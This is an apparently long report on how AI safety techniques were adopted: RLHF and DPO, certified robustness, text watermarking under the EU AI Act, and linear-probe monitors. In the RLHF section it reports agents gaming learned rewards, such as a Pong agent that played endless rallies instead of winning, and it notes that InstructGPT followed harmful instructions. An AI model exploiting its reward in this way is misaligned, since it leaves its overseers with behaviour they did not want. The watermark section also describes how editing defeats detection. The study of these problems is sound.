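Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this approach work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Two of the six authors listed their affiliation as OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and three as DeepMind, which belonged to Google. The group credited Riad Akrour and colleagues with the basic method, and Aaron Wilson and colleagues with the way of asking for judgements. Both earlier systems had handled small problems, and Wilson's group had tested theirs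 on simulated people. Christiano and colleagues also cited TAMER as a method that learned from real people in much simpler settings.

They gave safety as one of their motives. A hand-written reward for a robot that cleans tables will capture the goal only roughly, so the robot may earn a high reward without doing what its owner wanted.

In their experiments, agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. Each choice took three to five seconds. On eight robot tasks, about 700 comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were mixed. The agent playing Q*bert never got past the first level. In a driving game, the agent did better than the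 standard algorithm because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking.

The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward for a backflip. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show that people outside the team could have taught the robot.

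They also calculated that an Atari experiment needed about $25 of computing and five hours of labour, worth $36 at the American minimum wage, so human judgement had become cheap enough to use on large systems.

### How comparisons become a reward

Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person's choices depend on hidden rewards. If the first clip has a reward of r₁ and the second a reward of r₂, the chance that the person prefers the first is

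P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, and so do rewards of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings predict the results of games in a similar way.

Since nobody can observe the rewards, a neural network called the reward model estimates them. It assigns each clip a number, and training adjusts it until its numbers predict the choices people made. For each comparison, the penalty is −log of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. If it rated the clips 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if they picked the second. In the second case, training pushes the second clip's reward up and the first one's down.

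The formula simplifies how people choose. It implies that someone facing a large enough difference never makes a mistake, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. In the abstract of a talk at Stanford in May 2025, Knox treated such formulas as psychological models and proposed to discuss their accuracy and what happens when people's choices don't fit them.

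Once the reward model is ready, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to score well on it. The agent may find behaviour that the reward model rates highly but people would not. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The comparisons covered only a beginner's play, so the reward model was unreliable on later play. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

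### From Reddit summaries to paying customers

The next step was to apply the technique to language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to them, and used its scores as the reward for training the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

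They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model drifted from its starting point:

total reward = r − β log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the model now gives its summary, p₀ is the probability the starting model gave the same summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to judge, which reduces the risk of something like the endless rallies.

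Readers preferred a model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61 per cent of the time when the model had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on human preferences. The rate was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the gain came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points.

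Much of the work was unglamorous. In an earlier project, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. This time the researchers hired labellers through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with them. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Branscomb and Auerswald had observed that few academics have a reason to do this kind of work after a proof of principle. This team was employed to do it, and it also had a safety reason to continue, because it expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

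Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost any request a customer might make. They started with GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and trained it in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to customers' requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each request, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team used PPO to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

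In 85 per cent of comparisons, labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the source, the InstructGPT models invented facts in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, they produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3.

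The last training step used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a measure of total calculation), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their work concerned systems "in production in the real world with customers". This statement by the developer links RLHF to a product, which puts the technique at the top of the adoption scale by March 2022, less than five years after the experiments with robots and Atari games.

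### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF was awkward to run because developers had to keep several large models in memory, generate new text throughout training and tune an unstable algorithm. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and four colleagues (2023), all at Stanford University, showed how to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

Their method, known as DPO, starts from a fact about the penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used. Suppose a question has only two answers, and the starting model gives each half the time. A reward model scores the answers 2 and 1, and β is 0.5. The model that best balances reward against penalty then gives the first answer 88 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent.

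The calculation also works backwards. Dividing each answer's new probability by its old one, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives 0.5 × log(0.88 / 0.5), or 0.28, for the first answer and 0.5 × log(0.12 / 0.5), or −0.72, for the second. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between the original rewards. Anyone who knows the probabilities before and after training can therefore recover how much higher the reward model scored the first answer.

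In this sense the language model is already a reward model, and developers can train it directly on people's choices. For each pair, with w the answer people preferred and l the one they rejected, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[p(w) / p₀(w)] − β log[p(l) / p₀(l)] )

where σ is the same logistic function as before. The expression in the outer brackets is the difference between the two implied rewards, so the loss is the old penalty for a wrong prediction, with the language model making the prediction itself.

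Before training, p and p₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the model gives each answer an even chance of being preferred. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the starting model. Each pair has less effect on training as the model learns to rank its two answers correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could break down.

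The exact reward for one answer depends on a sum over all possible answers to the question, and a real question has too many to list. DPO needs pairs of answers because that sum is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit task. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat those written by people about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. In a direct comparison, human volunteers chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58 per cent of the time. These margins are modest, and a well-funded company might have got more out of PPO than a university group could. The stronger result was that DPO, a much simpler method, did at least as well as PPO with almost no tuning.

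The experiments used comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published and small models that anyone could download, so the Stanford group needed a frontier developer's model only to judge the results. The group trained no model larger than 6 billion weights and left open whether the method would work on larger ones.

### What Meta did with it

Fourteen months later, Meta answered that question at its own expense. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company used DPO to train its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion weights, nearly seventy times as many as the Stanford group's largest. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing at that scale and performed better, especially at following instructions.

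Meta had to modify the published method. Llama's answers contain special markers, such as one that shows where an answer ends. These appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once. Meta thought this was why the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Its engineers removed the markers from the loss and added a term, similar to one that other researchers had published, that stopped the preferred answers from becoming less likely.

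Meta also kept a reward model, which DPO was supposed to make unnecessary. For many requests, Meta generated between 10 and 30 answers, used the reward model to pick the best, and trained Llama to imitate it before applying DPO. Meta went through the whole cycle six times, collecting new comparisons each time and using mainly the latest ones for DPO. These rounds restored the continuing feedback that DPO lacks on its own. DPO learns from a fixed list of comparisons, and the Pong agent had shown the danger of that in 2017.

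Llama 3 is a clear case of adoption because Meta named the technique, cited the Stanford paper and released the model. DPO replaced the reinforcement learning step in Meta's training, but not the rest of the older system.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), written by March 2025, describes the method as simpler and more stable than RLHF. Evidence about what other developers use is weaker. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, contrasts Llama 3 with other model families "that employ RLHF", but doesn't specify which families or how large a part of their training RLHF is. It also exaggerates the contrast, since Llama 3 learned from human comparisons and a reward model too. The review is good evidence that learning from human preferences was still standard practice in 2025, but it can't establish which version of the method developers use in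 models released in 2026, or how much of the training depends on it.

### Who paid and who moved

| Step | Who did the work | Who paid | What they made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris agents, 2008 | University of Texas at Austin | National Science Foundation, DARPA | Paper |
| Robots and Atari games, 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | The two laboratories | Paper |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Paper, comparisons, code for running the models |
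| InstructGPT, 2022 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Paper, access to the models through OpenAI's interface |
| DPO, 2023 | Stanford | A graduate fellowship, a Stanford seed grant, the US Navy's research office | Paper |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Meta | Meta | Report, model weights |

Public and university money paid for early research, and companies paid for everything between a working demonstration and a product. OpenAI already had the large model, computing, customers and budget for labellers that an outside team would have had to find separately, so it avoided the funding gap that the valley of death model predicts at that middle stage. Meta was in the same position with DPO. The acknowledgments in the Texas and Stanford papers list ordinary research grants, with no sign of a bridge grant or a licence.

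A licence would have served little purpose, because a competent engineer can program the DPO loss from the printed formula. In the survey of industrial laboratories that Ferguson cited, managers also rated publications far above licences as a source of university research. Companies did buy labelling from outside, and a young firm such as Scale could make a business of supplying it.

The technique moved within and between companies with the people who worked on it. Paul Christiano worked on the 2017, 2020 and 2022 papers. Jan Leike was at DeepMind in 2017, and by 2022 he was helping to lead OpenAI's alignment team. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe worked on both the Reddit summaries and InstructGPT. By the time the InstructGPT paper came out, Amanda Askell, who co-wrote it, had moved to Anthropic, and Christiano to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote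 the 2017 and 2020 papers, now runs Anthropic, which in 2022 published the rated conversations that the Stanford group later used.

This fits what Branscomb told Congress in 1998, that moving people is the most powerful way to spread knowledge. He was thinking of young scientists leaving universities for companies, though, and most of these moves were between AI laboratories. The two transfers from universities seem to have relied on reading, because neither Knox nor Stone was an author of the 2017 paper and Meta cited Stanford's published work. Author lists also can't show that the moves were necessary. The papers were public, so Anthropic might have adopted RLHF without any former OpenAI staff, although people who had spent months training labellers probably knew things that the papers left out.

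Knox took the route that innovation policymakers usually have in mind, from research to a start-up. After his doctorate he went to the MIT Media Lab, according to Robohub's short profile, *Brad Knox*. He then founded Emoters, whose product, bots_alive, turned off-the-shelf toy robot spiders into simple pets. O'Reilly's page for a podcast interview, *Brad Knox on creating a strong illusion of life*, links to a National Science Foundation award for the product. The crowdfunding campaign for bots_alive met its goal in under two days, according to Make:'s *Do Humans Dream of Robotic Pets?* (2017).

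The inventor had a company, a public grant and willing customers, but none of these brought the idea closer to language models. According to Machine Design's *The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning*, work on the original method continued at Texas with the US Army Research Laboratory, which applied it to robots. Knox later returned to the university, and UT Austin's *Brad Knox* credits him with pioneering work on RLHF. An evaluator who measured the value of the original grants by tracking the start-up would have missed their most important result.

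### Usefulness to customers as an explanation

RLHF may have spread because it made products better. If so, its success is weak evidence about whether techniques that only reduce risk will be adopted. Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for any loss of performance that a safety technique causes, and warned that techniques with a high tax might not be adopted. Their own method had such a tax at first, as InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the last training step.

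A large commercial gain remained. OpenAI sold access to the model directly to people who preferred its answers, so it could keep much of the benefit. Ouyang and colleagues calculated that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. Meta's reasons for choosing DPO were also practical, since it used less computing and produced models that followed instructions better.

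The strongest evidence for the objection is that InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when the result could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers said that the same technique could teach a model to refuse, and that they planned to explore this later. The first version of the product had only the part that customers would pay for, which was following instructions. Refusing harmful instructions mostly benefits people other than the customer.

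The conversations that Anthropic published in 2022 contain judgements about harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Once a company has labellers, a reward model and a training pipeline, it can teach a model to refuse requests by collecting new comparisons, without building a new system. A company can fund a method because it is commercially useful and then also use it to protect other people. A safety technique that can use the same pipeline should therefore be easier to adopt than one that needs its own.

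It's also unclear how much difference the safety researchers made. By 2019, other groups had trained language models on human judgements for dialogue and translation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to improve a particular product, and a product team would probably have arrived at something like RLHF eventually. The safety motive may have determined when the technique arrived and how openly its developers wrote about it. That openness mattered because the Stanford group depended on the published data.

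The objection limits what this case can prove. RLHF shows that a technique can get from university research to widely used models without a start-up, a licence or a bridge grant if a company gains from finishing the work, but not what happens when the company gains nothing. If commercial usefulness was decisive, a technique that slows a model down, or that prevents harm customers never notice, should stall even when it is cheap and its method is published.

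## Certified robustness and text watermarking: unused and partly used techniques, 2019 to 2026

Engineers could program randomised smoothing and text watermarking from the published papers, as they could with DPO, but neither technique spread as quickly. Randomised smoothing is a way of proving that small changes to an image cannot fool a classifier, which is of little use to a company that runs a language model. Text watermarking hides a statistical signal in a model's writing so that software can recognise the text later. Google added it to its products voluntarily. OpenAI had a working version but did not release it, and did not announce a watermark for its European users until October 2026, after the European Union (EU) had made marking compulsory.

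### A proof that small changes do not matter

An image classifier assigns a picture to a class, such as "panda" or "lorry". An attacker can often make it give a wrong answer by altering the picture so slightly that people see no difference. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that many published defences had failed when stronger evaluators retested them, so a buyer learns little from a defence passing its inventors' own tests.

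Certified robustness replaces such tests with a proof. For a given picture, a certificate states a distance and guarantees that no alteration smaller than that distance can change the classifier's answer. In 2019, exact methods worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal values. Cohen and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch's AI centre, proved a guarantee that holds for a network of any size. Two other groups had already proposed the technique but proved weaker guarantees.

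Randomised smoothing adds random noise to every pixel of a picture, records the classifier's answer, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The most common answer becomes the final one. The noise is much larger than any change an attacker could make without people noticing, so it drowns that change out.

The guaranteed distance, or radius, is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the noise level, and p is the chance that the classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a share of the area under the bell curve into a number of standard deviations from the mean. Ninety per cent of the area lies below 1.28 standard deviations, so a noise level of 0.5 and a p of 0.9 give a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, the radius grows to 1.16. If p is 0.5, the radius is zero, because the slightest change could make another answer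 more common.

The proof considers the worst classifier that would still give the observed p. Altering the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The worst classifier for this move divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and its share of correct answers falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). An alteration of 0.3 lowers the share from 90 to 75 per cent, and one of 0.64 lowers it to 50 per cent, where the guarantee ends. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumption about how the classifier works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p alone.

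The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can turn one pixel from black to white, or shift a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. Most people would not notice either change in a photograph.

### A hundred thousand runs for one certificate

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it. Cohen and colleagues ran the classifier 100 times to find the most common answer, then 100,000 more times to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. The chance of a false certificate was at most one in a thousand. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, each certificate took 110 seconds.

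Producing an answer without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 runs it took 0.15 seconds, but the software returned no answer 12 per cent of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 runs, that fell to 1 per cent.

Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. At a noise level of 0.25, the smoothed classifier correctly named 67 per cent of unaltered ImageNet pictures, and for 49 per cent its answer was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. Certifying larger alterations required more noise. At a level of 1, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44 per cent, and for 12 per cent the answer was both correct and certified to a radius of 3.

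These costs would be much higher for a language model. If one answer costs a cent to generate, a hundred runs on a single request would cost a dollar, and a certificate would cost about $1,000. A company can afford this method for a few pictures a day in a factory or a hospital, but not for a public chatbot. By comparison, activation probes, which are small classifiers that read signals inside a model, can reuse the run that produces the answer.

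### Why pixel distance fits language poorly

A certificate that took less computation would still guarantee the wrong thing for text. It covers tiny changes to numbers, such as those that make up a picture, but a sentence consists of words, and adding half a unit of noise to the word "not" has no obvious meaning.

Researchers could count changed words instead, but that doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" changes one word but reverses an instruction, while rephrasing a request may change nearly every word and keep its meaning. A certificate covering any five changed words would therefore cover the deletion but not the rephrasing. The original method also assumes that an attacker must keep a picture looking the same, but someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot can phrase the request however they like.

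Language models' outputs also make certificates harder to apply. A classifier returns one of a fixed set of answers, so it makes sense to prove that its answer stays the same, but a language model can express an acceptable answer in many ways. Certificates are therefore better suited to a monitor that gives a yes-or-no verdict on a request than to the model that writes the answer.

Some of this may change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that cover regions of other shapes around an input, along with negative results about the method. Frontier models also accept images, where the original threat remains. But guaranteeing that a model responds alike to two requests with the same meaning would require a formula for distance in meaning, and no agreed formula exists.

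Randomised smoothing takes a lot of computation and fits language models poorly, so a frontier developer is unlikely to rely on it for them. A company could still use it to certify an image filter without announcing it. The technique's rating of "no known use" on the adoption scale is provisional because it rests on these arguments and not on a survey of developers' safeguards in 2025 and 2026.

Certified robustness also separates two obstacles that are grouped together in the Darwinian sea model. Branscomb and Auerswald thought projects often failed because managers could not judge a technologist's claims. A certificate largely removes that obstacle, since an engineer can check the proof and rerun the code that Cohen and colleagues published, but the manager may still have no use for the result.

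### Green words and red words

A language model chooses each token from a list of probabilities, and often several tokens would be suitable. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a way to use this freedom to put a signal in the text. Before the model picks a token, software seeds a random number generator with the previous token and a secret key, then uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often but can still pick red ones. The lists change with every token, so readers see no pattern. Anyone with the key can later rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the language model.

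Suppose the green list always contains a quarter of the vocabulary. People who write without knowing the lists will use about 50 green tokens in a passage of 200. A watermarked passage might contain 90. The test measures how surprising that is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the passage and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. The top of the fraction is 90 − 50, or 40. The bottom is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.12, which is how much the count typically varies by chance. The score is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss a threshold of 4, which unmarked text would pass about three times in 100,000.

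The method is weaker on short or edited passages. In a passage of 60 tokens with the same share of green, 27 are green where chance would give 15, and the score is only 3.6. Editing removes the signal from the replaced token and also weakens it in the next one, whose lists change. If an editor replaces every fourth token in the 200-token passage, about 100 tokens are green only at the chance rate, so the green count drops to about 70 and the score to 3.3.

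Predictable text carries almost no watermark signal, however long it is. When only one token makes sense, as in a quotation or a line of standard code, the watermark's bonus hardly affects the choice. A larger bonus would strengthen the signal but would sometimes make the model choose a worse word.

### SynthID-Text and its trial in Gemini

Even a moderate bonus distorts the text a little. Suppose a model would continue "the weather today is" with "warm" 90 per cent of the time and "cool" 10 per cent, and the two words fall on opposite lists. With a bonus of 2, "cool" appears about 1 per cent of the time when "warm" is green and 45 per cent when "cool" is green. Averaged over many keys, "cool" appears about 23 per cent of the time instead of 10.

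*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that can avoid this. It draws candidate words from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, using random scores set by the secret key. With two candidates, both are "warm" 81 per cent of the time and both are "cool" 1 per cent of the time. In the other 18 per cent of cases the word with the higher score wins, which is each word half the time. "Cool" therefore appears 1 + 9 = 10 per cent of the time, exactly as often as without the watermark. The words that appear still tend to have high scores, which a detector with the key can measure.

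SynthID-Text has a second mode that gives up a little quality for a stronger signal. In tests on several publicly available models, text marked by SynthID-Text was easier to detect than text marked by existing methods, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper. Google also tried the quality-preserving mode in live Gemini chats and compared about 20 million responses. It found no loss of quality and a negligible effect on the computing needed to run the model.

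That trial provided the evidence a product manager would want about speed and customers' reactions. An outside team could have written the algorithm, but it would have lacked Google's access to millions of Gemini users. The quality result comes from Google, which sells Gemini, and an average over millions of chats could hide losses in a few kinds of writing.

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* announced in May 2024 that the company was bringing the watermark to its main products. In August 2026, Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Google was marking most of the text its AI produced. InfoQ (2026) described the system as part of Gemini's production infrastructure and noted that Google had released code for other developers. This deployment puts text watermarking on the top step of the adoption scale. It is weaker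 evidence that outside research reached a developer, because Google built its own method, which differs from the green list.

### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated releasing a text watermark for about two years and that the watermark had been ready for about one. A person familiar with the project told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). By these dates, OpenAI's project began before the green-list paper appeared in January 2023.

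In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one, according to documents that the Journal saw and Willison (2024) quotes in *4th August 2024*. But Digital Trends reported that 69 per cent of ChatGPT users thought such a tool would be unreliable and would probably lead to false accusations of cheating.

Reports differ on a third figure. The Decoder (2024) wrote that the tool would put off nearly a third of users, while Digital Trends wrote that 30 per cent would leave for a different model. In the second version, the loss depends on what rivals do, because users would gain nothing by leaving ChatGPT if every chatbot marked its text.

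Both surveys are consistent with a problem of value capture. Watermarks mainly benefit teachers, editors and readers, who want to know where a text came from but pay OpenAI nothing. Some of OpenAI's paying customers would rather keep the source hidden. A company that considered only its own finances would therefore leave watermarking off, even if it cost nothing to run.

OpenAI gave a technical reason for not releasing its text watermark. In an update that Language Log quotes, it said the method was highly accurate and held up against local changes such as paraphrasing, but was weaker against wholesale changes such as machine translation. According to Digital Trends, the company also feared that outsiders would work out how the watermark operated and build tools to remove it. These weaknesses are real, but Google released SynthID-Text even though it also relies on a pattern of word choices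 that heavy rewriting can erase.

The documents don't show how much weight managers gave to each reason. Surveys about a hypothetical feature also tend to exaggerate how many people would leave, since respondents don't have to act on their answers. The commercial explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a leak and a few percentages.

### What European law now requires

The EU's AI Act took much of this decision away from the companies. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. Weil's *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists exceptions for tools that assist with editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

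The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office. Signatories can rely on its measures, while other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* reports that the final code accepts a single layer of marking for plain text, which cannot carry hidden file data as an image can. The first draft had required several layers for all content. Information Age listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft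 among the companies that had agreed to the rules.

Anthropic moved first among the companies that had not been marking text, announcing in August that new Claude models would carry a watermark. Information Age described it as a version of SynthID. Canakci (2026), in *Anthropic to embed hidden watermarks in Claude AI content*, reported that the marks would apply wherever people use those models, not only in Europe. OpenAI followed in October with a watermark called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* called text watermarking and detection early technologies "with significant limitations" and described a phased release, with researchers getting access to detection first. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, the marks cover ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex in the EU, and API customers can choose to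 turn them on.

| Company | Text watermark | When it announced marking in its products | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | May 2024 | Most of its AI-generated text, as reported in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID | August 2026 | New Claude models, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | October 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and other customers who choose it |

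OpenAI turned the watermark on by default only where the law also binds its competitors, as one would expect if it mainly feared losing users to a rival without a watermark. But competition did not stop every company. Google started more than two years before the legal duty applied, and Anthropic also watermarked text outside the EU, where the law did not require it. The law may also have influenced Google, because the European Parliament had approved the AI Act two months before Google's announcement.

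Some users soon objected to Anthropic's watermarking. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argued that a writing tool should not sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues, and a TechRadar headline quoted a prediction that Claude would "start hemorrhaging customers". Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters and major providers settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Bontcheva was defending her own code, but Google's live trial supports her on average quality. Data on whether customers left Claude would be better evidence about OpenAI's old fear than any survey, though other changes to the models would make the effect hard to isolate.

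### A legal duty without a pass mark

The law requires a mark but sets no clear standard for how well it must work. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking*, reported OpenAI's own tests of textGrain. The detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked passages. On one set of questions and answers, it found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token passages. In another test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 per cent, and replacing up to a quarter cut it to 17 per cent.

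Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays of that length, 100 of them written by ChatGPT. If nobody edits the text, the detector flags about 92 of the 100, along with 9 essays that students wrote. If the 100 students who cheated replace a quarter of the words, it flags 17 of their essays and the same 9 honest ones, so about a third of the accusations are false. The fear that 69 per cent of ChatGPT users expressed in 2023 was reasonable. The school could reduce false accusations by requiring a higher score, but it would then catch even fewer of the edited essays.

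Desmarais concluded that it was uncertain whether textGrain would satisfy the EU. A European Commission study (2026) had proposed criteria for judging such techniques, including resistance to editing and difficulty of forgery, and called existing techniques promising, with some reservations. Until regulators turn such criteria into numerical requirements, the threat of a fine gives companies a strong reason to watermark text, which would otherwise bring them almost no benefit. They have only a weak reason to use a good watermark, because one that survives editing earns them little more than one that does not.

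### Could engineering money have changed the outcome?

More funding could plausibly have helped turn randomized smoothing into a product. With the noise level at 0.5, a classifier that gives the same answer on every noisy copy can earn a certified radius of about 1.9 from 100,000 runs and about 1.2 from 1,000, so a hundredfold cut in computation reduces the largest possible radius by about a third. Funders could pay engineers to exploit that trade-off, run the noisy copies in parallel and adapt the method to the yes-or-no monitors that suit it best. A grant from the Bosch centre supported Cohen's work, but few companies had a reason to pay for the next step.

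Such work would reduce the computation needed per query but would not solve the problem of fit, because a certificate against small changes doesn't cover a request that someone has completely rewritten. Funding basic research into better measures of meaning might eventually help, but that research would still be looking for a missing idea, a stage that comes before the valley of death.

The argument for funding watermarking is that better engineering would have weakened OpenAI's objections. A watermark that survived translation and raised fewer false alarms would have been easier to defend to worried users. SynthID-Text shows that engineering can remove one objection, the loss of text quality. People outside the companies also contributed to progress, including Xiang Li, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who co-wrote the textGrain report.

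The timing of OpenAI's release counts against this argument. OpenAI was one of the best-funded companies in its field, and by the Journal's account its watermark had been ready for a year. If quality had been the main obstacle, the company should have waited for a robust watermark. Instead, in 2026, two months after the duty took effect, it released one that lost most of its detection power after moderate editing. The change in law explains that date better than a change in technology, although OpenAI developed a new method in between and may have been unwilling to release the old one under any law.

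Money could make more difference to detection. A teacher with a suspicious essay does not know which company's model wrote it, and each company's detector finds only that company's watermark. Anthropic limits its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and OpenAI is starting with researchers. The code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making the systems work together. A company gains little by building a detector that also recognises its rivals' text, so a public grant could plausibly get one built and used.

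## From interpretability research to working monitors, 2016 to 2026

Unlike a watermark, a monitor attached to a chatbot protects the company from a risk it fears, that its model will help someone build a weapon or break into a bank's computers. The main obstacle is the cost, because the company pays to run the monitor on every request, as it would with randomised smoothing. By 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each found a way to avoid most of this cost with linear probes, which university researchers had devised for a different purpose.

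The linear probe comes from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an answer. The same field produced sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious tool that has worked less well as a monitor.

### A weighted sum of activations

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, several thousand of them in a large model. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

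P(harmful) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function that RLHF uses to predict people's choices. Suppose a layer has only three activations, the probe's weights are 1.5, 2 and 0.5, and b is −3. A request with activations of 2, 0.4 and 1 gives a total of 1.3 and a probability of 0.79. A request with activations of 0.8, −0.5 and 2 gives a total of −1.8 and a probability of 0.14. A company that flags anything above 0.5 would flag only the first request.

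To train the probe, researchers run the model on requests already labelled harmful or harmless and adjust the probe's weights until its probabilities match the labels. The model does not change. It has to compute its activations anyway to answer, so the probe adds only some multiplication and addition.

Alain and Bengio, at the University of Montreal's Mila institute, introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They wanted to know what each layer of an image-recognition network contributed. They compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, a probe on the raw picture was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error fell at almost every step through the network, to 31 per cent at the last one they measured.

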